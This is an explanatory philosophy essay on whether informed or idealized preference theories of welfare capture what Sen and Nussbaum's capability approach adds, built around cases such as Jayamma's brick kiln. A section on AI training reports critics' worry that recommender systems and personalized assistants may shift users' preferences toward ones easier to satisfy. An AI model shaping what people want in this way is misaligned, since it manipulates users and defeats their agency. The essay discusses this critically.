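# Do informed or idealized preferences already capture what capabilities add?

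## Preferences, capabilities and the problem of adapted wants

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, not merely useful to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into three families. Hedonists say that pleasure makes a life go well, desire theorists say that getting what one wants does, and objective list theorists say that some goods improve a life whether or not the person wants them. Economists have mostly sided with the desire theorists. According to Fumagalli's *Preferences versus opportunities* (2022), normative welfare economics (the branch that judges policies by how well people fare under them) uses preference satisfaction as its standard and commonly infers preferences from people's choices.

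Since around 1980 the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have proposed judging people's lives by what they are really able to do and be, rather than by how well their wants are satisfied. One of their main reasons is that people who have never had much tend to stop wanting more, so a measure of welfare based on satisfied wants may rate a bad life as a good one. Defenders of the older standard reply that this is a problem only for uncorrected wants, and that wants corrected for ignorance and error would give everything the newer standard gives.

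### Three kinds of preference

On a preference satisfaction theory of welfare, a person does better the more fully things turn out as that person prefers. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, and it is satisfied when the preferred option comes about, whether or not the person feels satisfied. A mother who wants her son abroad to recover from an illness has her preference satisfied when he recovers, even if she never hears about it. Earlier welfare economists valued states of mind and used desires to measure them. According to *Desire-fulfillment theory*, a chapter in a handbook on the philosophy of well-being, their successors came to think that well-being consists in the satisfaction itself. The economist John Harsanyi called the underlying principle "preference autonomy", which holds that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his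 own wants and his own preferences". The principle is appealing because it lets nobody else overrule a person about that person's own life.

The first problem with preferences is that they can rest on mistakes. In an example from the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2004), Richard really wants Mexican food and goes to a neighbourhood dive to get it. He does not know that the salsa is full of salmonella, and two days later he dies.

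Richard's *actual preferences* are the rankings he happens to have, whatever their causes. He ranked dinner at the dive first, and he got it. He presumably also preferred to go on living, so even a theorist who counts only actual preferences can fault the evening, though not for failing to satisfy his preference about dinner. His *informed preferences* are the ones he can form with accurate information and considered judgment, short of perfection. If he had seen the kitchen, he would have eaten somewhere else. His *ideal preferences* are the ones he would have with full information and unlimited powers of reasoning. He would then know the state of every kitchen in town, what each dish would do to his arteries by the age of seventy, and how the evening bears on everything else he cares about. He might stay at home and cook beans. Anyone could have told the real Richard about the salsa, but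 nobody can show him everything his ideal preferences depend on and watch what he does.

Few philosophers defend actual preferences as the measure of a good life. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing welfare utility and quality of life* rejects them because people can get what they actually want and be worse off for it, and turns to informed desires instead. Harsanyi likewise replaced "manifest" preferences, which show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs or careless thinking, with "true" ones, which a person would have with all the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning, and a state of mind most conducive to rational choice. These are close to fully ideal preferences. Here, *idealized preferences* covers informed and ideal preferences, preferences that a person endorses on reflection, and "laundered" preferences, where a theorist removes or corrects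 some preferences (malicious ones, say) before counting the rest.

### Functionings and capabilities

Sen first set out the alternative in his 1979 Tanner Lectures. A *functioning* is something a person actually is or does, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. A *capability* is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. A person's *capability set* is all the combinations of functionings open to that person. Someone who takes the bus to work but could as easily have walked or cycled achieves one of these functionings, but their capability set includes all three. The set consists of combinations because some functionings limit others. For example, someone who walks an hour to work has less time to spend with their children.

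Sen argues that counting what people own is not enough, because people convert the same goods into different lives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* retells his example of a bicycle, which provides transport for most people but not for a person without legs. Even if that person found the bicycle delightful, they would still have no way of getting about. Writers on capabilities call the conditions that decide what someone can make of a good "conversion factors". *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for AI models, sorts them as Sen does: personal factors such as health, disability and literacy; environmental factors, meaning the physical and economic surroundings; and social factors, which range from the law to the people who hold power over someone. Because of these factors, two people with the same legal right and the same money can have quite different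 options.

People can also have the same functioning but different capabilities. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may be equally undernourished, but only the person who is fasting could eat. Sen wants assessments of how people fare to include that difference as well as their physical condition.

The two founders differ on how to decide which functionings matter. Sen leaves it to public reasoning and democratic decision. Nussbaum draws up a list of central capabilities and argues that every government should secure each of them for every citizen up to a threshold. She makes capability the political goal and leaves citizens to choose whether to take up the functioning.

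### Two cases from India

Two groups of people come up repeatedly in this dispute, and both appear in Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000).

Jayamma lived in a squatters' settlement on the outskirts of Trivandrum, in the southern Indian state of Kerala. For about forty-five years she worked at a brick kiln, carrying 500 to 700 bricks in an eight-hour day, twenty at a time on a plank balanced on her head. She never earned more than five rupees a day, and whether she worked at all depended on the weather. Men typically carried bricks for a while and then moved up to moulding them or loading the kiln, which was lighter and safer and paid up to twice as much. Employers never considered women for those jobs or let them learn the skills. Her husband usually spent his wages on tobacco, drink and meals out, while she supported the household on hers and did all the housework. When she grew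 too old to carry bricks, the village office refused her a widow's pension because she had able-bodied sons, even though they refused to support her.

In Nussbaum's chapter on adaptive preferences, Jayamma does not protest at the lower pay for heavier work or the lack of promotion. She accepts them as the way things are and will be, and she does not think the division of labour at the kiln is bad. The book's introduction, *Feminism and International Development*, describes her slightly differently, saying that "she feels she has a bad deal" and sees no way of changing it. This small difference matters because a woman who wants better pay, thinks she cannot get it and keeps quiet has not adapted her wants, and a preference theorist can easily call her badly off. (The philosopher H. E. Baber reads Jayamma in roughly this way.) Only the Jayamma of the later chapter, who sees nothing wrong, is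 a problem for the theory.

The second case is clearer. In a desert area outside Mahabubnagar, Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this. They knew no other way to live, and did not consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unsanitary. After the programme they were much less content. They petitioned the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, kept flies off their food and washed more often. When asked what had changed most in their lives, they answered almost in chorus, "We are cleaner now." Nussbaum reports that they were happy with the improvements and would not have gone back.

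### The charge and the reply

An *adaptive preference* is one that has shifted towards what is available because better options were out of reach. The political theorist Jon Elster modelled the idea on the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. His version requires that the person once wanted what they now reject. Sen's version is wider and includes lifelong habituation, which is needed to cover the women of Andhra Pradesh, who had never known clean water and so had no earlier wish to give up. Nussbaum does not think every adaptation is regrettable. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she thinks it is often good to drop such ambitions.

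Sen and Nussbaum object that measuring welfare by preference satisfaction can hide deprivation. If welfare is the extent to which people get what they want, it can be raised either by giving them more of what they want or by lowering their wants to match what they have. When poverty and subordination lower people's wants, their measured welfare rises though nothing in their lives improves. Sen's examples are the beggar, the landless labourer, the overworked servant and the subdued housewife, who come to terms with their lot because they have to get through the day. He also cites a 1944 survey near Calcutta in which 45.6 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows ranked their health as "ill" or "indifferent", though widows tended to be more deprived. Nussbaum is most troubled by the political consequences. Anyone who treats all existing preferences as equal has to conclude that the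 women outside Mahabubnagar did not need clean water, because they were not agitating for it.

Nussbaum aims this argument at "subjective welfarism", the view that all existing preferences count equally in social choice. Her main concern is how a country should choose its basic political principles, though she thinks the same defects make preferences a poor measure of the quality of life. But a theorist who never proposed to count raw preferences can accept nearly everything she says about the two cases and still keep a preference theory of welfare.

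A defender of informed preferences can reply that the Andhra Pradesh women lacked information about their own health. Once they had it, they wanted clean water, and they presumably would have wanted it earlier if someone had told them. Their informed preferences were unsatisfied all along, so a theory based on informed preferences implies that they were badly off, because of what they themselves would have wanted and not because of an outside expert's list. The economist Christopher Bliss, who defends preferences as the measure of living standards, allows for this when he grants that people in a poor country may not realize how unhealthy they are.

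The reply is harder to apply to Jayamma. She could already see that men got promoted and women did not, so if her contentment was real, facts about the kiln would not have changed it. A defender has to ask what she would have chosen if the kiln had offered her the moulding job, for example, or what she would have come to want after thinking about her situation without fear and without a lifetime of being told it was women's lot. These corrections go further than giving Richard a hygiene report, and philosophers disagree about whether they succeed. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, answers the main objections from economics and the philosophy of science and argues that economists may rely on the informed version. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, denies that satisfying preferences constitutes well-being even when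 they are "informed, rational, and generally spruced up".

### The same charge against AI training

The argument now also interests people who train AI systems. *Preference learning* means training a system on people's choices or ratings so that it produces what they prefer. According to *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), the dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a language model's replies. Developers use those judgments to fit a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much people would favour any given reply. They then adjust the first model until its replies score well. Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how choices relate to preferences. The most common one, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), is that the probability that a person makes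 choice c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the utility the person can expect from c and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β approaches infinity they always choose the option with the highest expected utility for them.

On that assumption, departures from what a person really wants are random errors, but choices shaped by adaptation are consistent. If a woman keeps passing over a training course because women at her workplace never get promoted, a system that learned from her choices would infer, with growing confidence, that she does not much care for training. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applies Sen's point to AI: people who have had few opportunities may want less because they think it is all they are entitled to, so a system that responds to preferences alone may act on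 data that "reflects entrenched discrimination". Gabriel treats informed preferences and objective interests as separate possible targets for AI, and places capabilities under objective interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think informed preferences are a partial remedy, suited to a person whose wants change through learning. When wants have adapted to an oppressive setting, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, and it is unclear which of them an assistant should serve.

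Critics also worry that an AI system may shape the preferences it satisfies, a problem that does not arise in the brick kiln case. Recommender systems can gain an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies this result to personalized assistants, which take a user's currently inferred preferences as their target. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if expressed preferences are the only standard, nobody can tell a system that respects people's agency from one that wins compliance by shaping what they want. Some researchers would therefore have AI systems protect what people are able to do instead of targeting learned preferences, as in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026).

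How strongly the objection from adapted wants applies depends on the kind of training. Much of the feedback that developers collect concerns narrow matters, such as how well a reply follows an instruction, and a person with very low expectations of life can judge that as well as anyone. The objection applies much more strongly to an assistant that learns one person's wants over several years and arranges more and more of that person's affairs to suit them.

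In both settings, the disagreement depends on whether the critic can find a person who has everything they would prefer after every correction a preference theorist can justify, yet still lacks something that capabilities track. The women of Andhra Pradesh before the programme are not such a case, since better information alone would have changed what they wanted. A defender of idealized preferences cannot rule out such cases by stipulating that an ideally reasonable person wants whatever is on Nussbaum's list, because the standard would then come from the list rather than from anyone's preferences.

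## The case that idealized preferences are enough

Defenders of idealized preferences can avoid borrowing from Nussbaum's list only if they have a way of correcting preferences that starts from a person's own wants and accepts whatever results. Several philosophers and economists have worked out such corrections. They hope that people who know enough and think clearly will want health, schooling, decent work and a say in their own affairs. A list of capabilities would then be a summary of informed wants rather than an alternative to them.

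### Why correct preferences at all

People can want what harms them, as Richard does at the dive. They can also fail to want what they would love. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes someone who would love the taste of pineapple but has no desire to try it.

An outside expert with a list of good things could correct both mistakes. But on the philosopher Peter Railton's view, as Sobel reports it, an account of a person's good must also not be "intolerably alienating." What is good for people has to suit them and be something they could find compelling. Correcting people's own wants seems to meet this demand while still allowing that people can be wrong about their good. A parent who tells a child "try it, you might like it" overrides what the child wants now, but appeals only to what would please that child.

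The philosopher David Enoch thinks idealizing desires is a cheat. If wanting something is what makes it good, he asks, why correct our desires? It makes sense to put a fresh battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, nobody would have a reason to improve the watch. Enoch suspects that theorists correct desires to reach answers they already believe on other grounds.

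Sobel replies to Enoch with the analogy of an ice cream tasting. The organizers clean people's palates between flavours and vary the order so that each taster learns what each flavour is really like. They can do this without any opinion about which flavour ought to win. A desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, a desire for the option as the person imagines it, not as it is. This seems a good answer to Enoch, but it only justifies a theorist in correcting people's ideas of their options, including what it would be like to experience them. It gives no reason to discard a preference because it is servile or because poverty produced it.

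### What the correction consists of

Harsanyi's account stays closest to correcting ordinary mistakes. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he grants that people sometimes want what is bad for them, but thinks this can only mean that what they want conflicts with their own deeper preferences. (He also excludes sadism, envy and other antisocial preferences from social welfare, which raises separate questions.) Ten years later, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he gave the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and wants drug B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. Ron's informed preference is for drug A, because he would want it if he knew the medical facts.

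Addiction is a harder case, which Harsanyi leaves to the addict's own informed judgment. If an addict weighs the facts, concludes that he should stop and seeks medical help, then stopping is his informed preference, even if he gives in to nearly every urge. If he weighs the facts just as carefully and decides to go on, Harsanyi accepts that preference too. He excludes only what he calls spurious preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands all day or a fashionable taste that someone has talked himself into.

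Harsanyi also explains how sensible people come to have preferences they would not have if they knew more. People repeat what has satisfied them, usually after trying very few alternatives. A habitual coffee drinker is right that coffee satisfies him, but he has never compared it with most other morning drinks. This hardly matters for coffee, but the same mechanism could account for much of what Sen calls adaptation, since a woman who has carried bricks for most of her life has tried very few kinds of work.

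Richard Brandt, an American philosopher, proposed a procedure for correcting desires. A person considers the facts relevant to a desire, repeatedly and vividly and at suitable moments, and sees whether the desire survives. Brandt called this "cognitive psychotherapy", though he wanted only facts and logic to change the desire, not a therapist's judgment about which desires are worth having. One person may lose a desire this way while another keeps it.

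James Griffin's preference theory requires more than knowledge of the facts. It counts a desire when it is "formed by appreciation of the nature of its object", a phrase from his book *Well-Being* quoted in *Griffin, James Patrick (1933- )* (Skelton 2011). Such appreciation requires freedom from logical error, enough information (though not necessarily all of it) and good concepts. Griffin thought that people who met these conditions would want deep personal relations, understanding, accomplishment, enjoyment, autonomy and liberty, together with "the basic capabilities that enable one to act". He therefore includes capabilities among the goods on the grounds that informed people would want them.

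Some people do not want these goods, which makes trouble for the theory. Griffin says that anyone who fails to see accomplishment as valuable lacks understanding. Skelton objects that this makes the theory as insensitive to individual differences as the objective lists that Griffin rejected. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem with John Rawls's example of a man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in various lawns. He knows that the information is useless and that nobody cares, and he makes no logical error. A theorist who wants to deny that counting grass is good for him has to demand that he properly appreciate the nature of what he wants, and his wanting it then matters much less. Brandt would accept that counting is good for him. A defender who wants to claim that preferences are enough without relying on a list should stay close to Brandt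 and Harsanyi, and accept that a few odd people will not want everything on the list.

Harsanyi thought informed preferences would hold few surprises, because people's basic desires are much alike. His own list includes good health, physical and economic security, work that suits one's abilities, and freedom to control one's own life, which overlaps heavily with lists of capabilities. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon had argued that people want such things because they see that they are good. Harsanyi thought instead that they are good for people because of what people are like and what they want. On his view, creatures with no desire for company might understand that a friend can be useful in an emergency, but friendship would have no value for them in itself.

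### Advice from a better-informed self

Asking what a person would want if they knew everything is an obvious way to find their ideal preferences, but it can miss things the actual person needs. Someone who knew everything would have no use for a library card, for example, even if the actual person needs one. Railton (1986) notes in *Moral Realism* that the ideal version of a person presumably wants no more information, since there is none left to get, though the actual person may need more.

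Railton therefore asks instead what an idealized version of a person would want for the actual one. The idealized version, A+, is the actual person, A, with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination, and faultless reasoning about means to ends. On Railton's account, something is good for A if A+ would want A to want it, were A+ to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. Philosophers call this the *ideal-adviser* form of the theory, and according to Fumagalli both the informed and the ideal versions of preference satisfaction now take this form.

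Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels miserable and longs for a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he can't tell this from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help, and on balance he would want Lonnie to want them. Tad, another traveller in the same state, happens to want clear liquids and drinks them. He perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Railton thinks this difference helps show that the interests Lonnie-Plus identifies are real, because people tend to do better when they act on wants that match such interests.

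The adviser takes into account much of what Sen says preference theories leave out. To advise Lonnie, Lonnie-Plus has to know about his body, his tastes, what is available nearby and what he can get used to. These are largely what writers on capabilities call conversion factors. An adviser who knew them would not recommend a bicycle to the person without legs in Sen's example.

Jayamma's adviser has a harder job, because Railton asks what an adviser would want someone to seek if placed in that person's actual circumstances, and Jayamma's include a kiln that never promotes women. Jayamma-Plus might well tell her to carry the bricks and not worry. That could be sound advice even if Jayamma is badly off. To know whether she is, a preference theorist has to know how she ranks her life at the kiln against lives that nobody will offer her.

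### How much information is enough

Fumagalli defends only the middle of the three versions. He rejects actual preferences because they often rest on mistakes, change with the description of the options, or result from adaptation. He also rejects ideal preferences, calling that version "extreme (and untenable)". Its critics doubt, among other things, that a being with unlimited knowledge is enough like the actual person to speak for them.

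Informed preferences have to meet information conditions, which concern how accurately people understand their options and circumstances, and consistency conditions, which concern how their preferences fit together. The usual example of a consistency condition is transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C. A person who instead prefers C to A can lose money indefinitely by paying a little each time to swap C for B, B for A, and A for C again. Fumagalli allows that both kinds of condition come in degrees, and that how much a person needs to know may depend on who they are and what they are choosing. Ron, for example, needs to know which drug works, but he doesn't need to be trained in pharmacology.

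Fumagalli then answers five objections. The economist Robert Sugden and others complain that such theories assume a flawless "inner rational agent" inside each person. Fumagalli replies that the theories only set conditions on preferences and need not assume an inner agent who meets them. Others doubt that economists can work out what a person's informed preferences are. He answers that most people's choices are consistent enough to be a starting point, and that people tend to revise intransitive choices once they notice them. Researchers can also use eye-tracking to see whether people looked at all the options, and factual questions to see whether they understood them. If the price someone will pay for a thing varies with how a seller presents it, economists can at least estimate a range.

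Two more objections concern the concept of preference itself. Some critics say economists use the word for several different things, including patterns of choice and states of mind. Fumagalli thinks different uses can suit different purposes. Other critics would replace preferences with something more basic, such as desires or brain activity, but he argues that these replacements face problems at least as serious.

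The remaining objection, which matters most to the dispute about capabilities, is that satisfying informed preferences does not constitute well-being. Hausman makes this objection, and the philosopher Richard Kraut agrees. Fumagalli answers that philosophers disagree about some cases but agree about many others, and that every theory of welfare has contested cases. This shows that economists may reasonably use informed preferences, but not that informed preferences capture everything a capability theorist cares about, because Jayamma is one of the contested cases. None of the five objections is about adaptation, which Fumagalli mentions as a weakness of actual preferences. His two conditions do not obviously remove that weakness, since Jayamma could meet both and still be content.

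One method Fumagalli defends, developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, treats one option as clearly better for people than another if they never choose the second when the first is available. The moulding job was never available to Jayamma, so her choices don't show how she would rank it. Fumagalli also accepts evidence from hypothetical choices, and a preference theorist will have to rely on that evidence for options that were always closed to someone.

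### Preferences nobody feels

Nussbaum infers what the women in her examples want partly from how they feel. The women outside Mahabubnagar felt no anger, and Jayamma did not waste energy being upset. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, thinks this inference is the mistake. For Baber, a preference is a disposition to choose. A person prefers x to y if she would choose x over y after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. People can therefore be wrong about their own preferences, or unaware of them. A student who has never heard of Sanskrit may sign up for Spanish, but if he would have chosen Sanskrit had he known it existed, he preferred Sanskrit all along.

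Harsanyi had already separated preference from strength of feeling. His example is Jack, a heavy smoker who decides that the pleasure is not worth the risk and seeks medical help, but keeps smoking. Jack's urge to smoke may be stronger than his wish to stop, and he almost always gives in to it, but Harsanyi still says that Jack prefers to stop. Baber goes further and says that someone can prefer something without feeling any desire for it.

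Preferences also differ from desires in that a person can simply desire a thing, but can only prefer it to something else. Satisfying a preference may therefore leave her in a terrible state, because people prefer almost any condition, however bad, to something worse. A woman who stays with a violent husband because she would otherwise be on the street gets what she prefers, but her life is still miserable. Baber concludes that preferences show which of two states is better for someone, not whether she is doing well in absolute terms. A person's preferences also cover options she doesn't have, such as jobs that nobody will ever offer her.

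Baber then writes out the ranking she attributes to Jayamma, from best to worst:

1. A better job, and no outrage or frustration
2. The present job, and no outrage or frustration
3. The present job, with outrage and frustration

As long as the better job is out of reach, the best Jayamma can do is not dwell on it. Baber calls this "life-adjustment" and thinks it entirely rational, because Jayamma sees what happens to women in her position and concludes that she won't get the job. "Life-improvement" would mean getting it. Jayamma ranks having the job above not dwelling on its absence, so improving her life is better for her than adjusting to it. It remains better after she has adjusted, because adjusting changes what she feels but not what she would choose.

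If the ranking is right, it answers Sen and Nussbaum's objection that a preference standard counts people as better off when they come to want less. The objection succeeds against a theory that equates welfare with satisfying felt desires, since getting rid of a craving would then do as much good as satisfying it, and would often be easier. On Baber's theory, losing the craving moves Jayamma only from the third line to the second. Baber compares this with her own diet. She has trained herself to walk past the bread and cheese in the supermarket and no longer craves them, but she would still eat them if she could do so without gaining weight, and she would be better off.

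Baber also thinks Nussbaum's list gives too little guidance when resources are scarce. For example, it includes a life of normal length but does not settle whether to spend money on keeping people in rich countries alive past eighty-five or on keeping people in poor countries alive to a much younger age. Preference rankings at least include each person's own priorities, though Baber admits that they do not settle whose priorities should come first and that a preference theorist needs a separate principle of fairness to decide this.

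Because Baber thinks poor women already prefer better lives, she sees no need to reform their wants. She would give them money and public goods such as decent roads, reliable electricity and adequate policing. Money alone would not have made Jayamma a brick moulder, but Baber also wants to dismantle the unjust institutions that keep women from getting what they prefer.

### How to tell whether the preference is there

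All of this depends on Jayamma actually preferring the better job. Baber says that Jayamma "would jump at one if it were on offer", but nobody offered her one. Baber fairly objects that Nussbaum is speculating about what Jayamma thinks of her rights, but Baber's own claim is speculative too. It is plausible, given how much better the men's jobs were, and more so if Jayamma felt she had a bad deal, as Nussbaum's introduction says.

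Baber has better evidence from women who did get a new option. Vasanti, another woman in Nussbaum's book, stayed for years with a husband who beat her because she believed she would otherwise have to beg and sleep in the street. When she found that her family would take her back, contrary to custom, she left him. Her values need not have changed. Baber reads the Andhra Pradesh case the same way. It is hard to believe the women would have said, before the programme arrived, that they liked dirty water and enjoyed being malnourished.

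Baber's use of survey data is less convincing. Between 2003 and 2013 the share of Nigerian women who said a husband may beat his wife fell from 44 to 21 per cent, and in Benin from 39 to 10 per cent over a similar period. Baber suggests that many of the women had been reporting the local rules, and that schooling and the media then taught them that people elsewhere live by different ones. She may be right, but the figures would look the same if the women had changed their minds about what is acceptable.

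The same doubt applies, less strongly, whenever someone accepts a new option, because her choice today does not prove that she preferred it yesterday. When the grapes come within reach and Elster's fox jumps for them, Elster thinks its desire had disappeared and returned. Baber thinks the fox preferred the grapes throughout, though she and Elster agree about everything it does. Baber can reply that her definition settles the disagreement, because if the fox would have jumped for the grapes at any time, it preferred them all along.

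That reply works well when the offer only makes the option available or comes with facts the person lacked, but badly when months of persuasion come first. With enough pressure, people can come to choose all sorts of things, and it would be odd to say they had preferred all of them from the start. So the disagreement about Andhra Pradesh is largely about what the government programme did. Nussbaum says it challenged "entrenched preferences", while Baber says it supplied information. The women had not known they were malnourished, which supports Baber's account.

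For Jayamma, the fairest test would be a real offer without persuasion. Suppose a kiln opened the moulding jobs to women at the men's rate of pay and let anyone who disliked the work go back to carrying. If the women applied, Baber's ranking would look right. Baber warns that people may hesitate at first because experience has given them good reason to doubt promised improvements. That is reasonable, but a theorist who blames every refusal on distrust will never find a case that counts against the theory. Letting the women try the job first would help separate distrust from a real preference for carrying bricks.

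Baber accepts that some people would refuse even then. Her example is the Stockholm bank robbery of 1973, in which several employees became attached to the men holding them hostage. One hostage, Kristin Ehnmark, telephoned the prime minister and begged him to let her leave with the robbers. The hostages were not eager to escape when they had the chance, and Baber concludes that their preferences really had changed. She thinks such changes are rare, and probably rare among poor women too, though she has no count of cases. She also allows that some women who know about other ways of living may still prefer a code that subordinates them.

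Suppose that Jayamma were like the hostages. She knows what moulding involves, has tried it, is sure that nobody would punish her for taking the job, and still prefers to carry bricks. The first two lines of her ranking would then swap places. On Baber's theory, the moulding job would make her worse off, and being shut out of it would not harm her, unless preferences she might have had also count, as Baber proposed in 2010. A preference theorist who still wanted to call her deprived would have to find a fault in her refusal other than ignorance, as Griffin did with people who see no value in accomplishment.

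## The case that capabilities add something

A capability theorist has no need to find fault with a Jayamma who would turn down the moulding job. Men at the kiln can become moulders and women cannot, so she lacks an opportunity whatever she would do with it. Sen and Nussbaum have several reasons for thinking that this matters, and it is possible to accept some of them and reject others. They come to four claims:

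1. Wanting or enjoying something is not the same as valuing it.
2. The options a person has matter apart from the one they take.
3. Some deprivations are bad even for people who accept them.
4. What others owe a person should depend on that person's opportunities, not on how easy they are to please.

### Wanting and valuing

Economists have used "utility" to mean pleasure, the fulfilment of desire, or whatever people choose. Sen argues in *The Standard of Living* (1985) that none of these is the same as judging something to be worth having. People can say without contradiction that they still value a thing but have learnt to be happy without it. They can also strongly desire something they do not value, as Harsanyi's smoker does.

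Sen thinks that people usually desire things because they value them, and that it makes little sense to say they value things because they desire them. If someone says she values music lessons because she desires them, she hasn't explained much. He allows exceptions, such as satisfying one's curiosity, where the wanting is part of the activity. He adds that when poor people don't desire something, this may show only that they lack hope and are afraid of disappointment. A woman who has stopped wanting an education may still value one, and Sen is interested in what she would value on "serious and fearless reflection".

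Sen answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that the question arises only when someone rejects a person's own evaluation of her life. An official who sets aside a woman's contentment does not overrule her if she judges that her life is going badly.

The argument works well against theories based on pleasure or felt desire. It is weaker against Harsanyi, whose "true" preferences are already close to considered valuations, and fearless reflection looks like one more way of idealizing preferences. Baber's view is more vulnerable because she defines a preference as a disposition to choose. Sen objects that people choose things for the glory of their football team or the benefit of a great-aunt, and may gain little themselves.

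### Options nobody takes

Suppose someone can live in any of four ways, A, B, C or D, and chooses A. Then B, C and D become unavailable. Sen says it is "not absurd" to think that this person's standard of living has fallen, even though they go on living exactly as before.

Standard consumer theory implies that people lose nothing when options they would not have chosen disappear. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) explains why using the budget set, which contains every bundle of goods a consumer can afford. Economists value the set only by the bundle the consumer picks, so if every other bundle disappeared, they would count the consumer as exactly as well off.

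In an example from *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), Natasha would have chosen to go out for the evening, but someone forces her to go. She does what she would have done anyway, yet she has lost some freedom. Sen distinguishes the process aspect of freedom, which an order plainly violates, from the opportunity aspect, which an order may also affect if having alternatives is part of having opportunities. Much of what seems wrong in Natasha's case is that someone is ordering her around. The example of the four ways of life tests more cleanly whether options matter in themselves, because B, C and D could disappear by accident, without anyone giving orders.

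Sen also makes the point to people who care only about what others actually do and are. Fasting means going without food when one could eat, so an accurate description of what a faster is doing already includes the option of eating. Sen calls functionings described this way "refined".

Sen thinks freedom depends on how good a person's options are, not only on how many there are. If x is better than y, then a choice between x and z is better than a choice between y and z, though both offer two options. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of eradicating malaria from a region. This adds no option and removes the "option" of living with malaria there, but people become freer to live lives they have reason to value.

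Sen makes a fairly modest version of the claim. He thinks it largely right to judge living standards by what people actually achieve, and his own comparisons often do so. Sen notes that in 1984 South Africa had about seven times the income per head of Sri Lanka or China, but its life expectancy was 54 years, compared with 70 in Sri Lanka and 69 in China. A long life is an achievement, but he also takes these figures as a sign of what people were free to do, since nearly everyone who can live longer does. This inference depends on knowing what people would choose, so even a capability theorist has a use for facts about preferences.

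### Deprivations that people accept

Sen describes a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen finds it impossible to believe that this man is doing well just because he is happy.

The example is a reason not to rely on contentment, but a defender of informed preferences can give the usual reply that the man would want more if he thought about it properly. The claim is a problem for that defender only if it covers people who would not want more even after thinking about it properly.

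Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, argues that a theory of justice needs entitlements that are "to some extent independent" of the preferences people happen to have. She does not require people to use these entitlements. The American Amish believe it is wrong to take part in political life, but they endorse the right of citizens to vote. An Amish man who stays at home on election day is not deprived of anything, but he would be if the law barred him from voting, even though he would spend the day the same way.

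This makes the claim easier to believe, because Nussbaum need not say that Jayamma ought to mould bricks, or that carrying them is bad for a woman who has tried both and prefers carrying. She can say that Jayamma is badly treated as long as only men can get the better job at the kiln. It is harder to settle whether that exclusion also makes Jayamma's own life go worse, and a preference theorist will dispute that it does.

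### What others owe

Two neighbours lose the use of their legs. One accepts it within a year, while the other remains miserable, and the council can afford to build a ramp for only one of them. If it builds the ramp for whoever is less satisfied, the first man loses his claim because he coped well.

Sen thinks that comparisons of this kind are unfair to people whom hardship has taught to want little.

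Nussbaum similarly holds that the right to vote is a basic entitlement and riding a motorcycle without a helmet is not, whatever people would pay for each. Some motorcyclists might pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote, and some might even want to be paid to vote.

The preferences the neighbours would have if they were better informed might show that both would like to get out of the house, but not whose need is greater. A ranking of one person's options, like the one Baber wrote out for Jayamma, contains no comparison with anyone else. Harsanyi and others have tried to make such comparisons by asking whether somebody would rather be person i or person j. Sen doubts that these imaginary choices are relevant and finds the answers hard to interpret.

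This claim is about justice, so someone could accept or reject it whatever their view of well-being. They could consistently believe both that a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies informed preferences and that governments should distribute opportunities. Baber grants that she needs a separate principle of fairness.

### Mill and the basic importance of freedom

Utilitarians may feel they already knew much of this. Qizilbash (2006), in *Capability, Happiness and Adaptation in Sen and J. S. Mill*, finds strong similarities between Sen's views and those of John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian. Mill valued the capability to be happy, and he thought that happiness consists in exercising certain capabilities, including the higher faculties. He also recognized that people can adapt to limited opportunities, and because he distinguished happiness from contentment, he could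 say that such people are contented but not happy. Qizilbash concludes that these views are consistent with Mill's utilitarianism.

Sen replied that a utilitarian can value capabilities only for the happiness they bring, whereas he gives freedom basic importance. If schools make girls happier, both Mill and Sen will want schools. But if schooling made no difference to anyone's happiness in some village, Sen would still have a reason to regret its absence, and a utilitarian would not.

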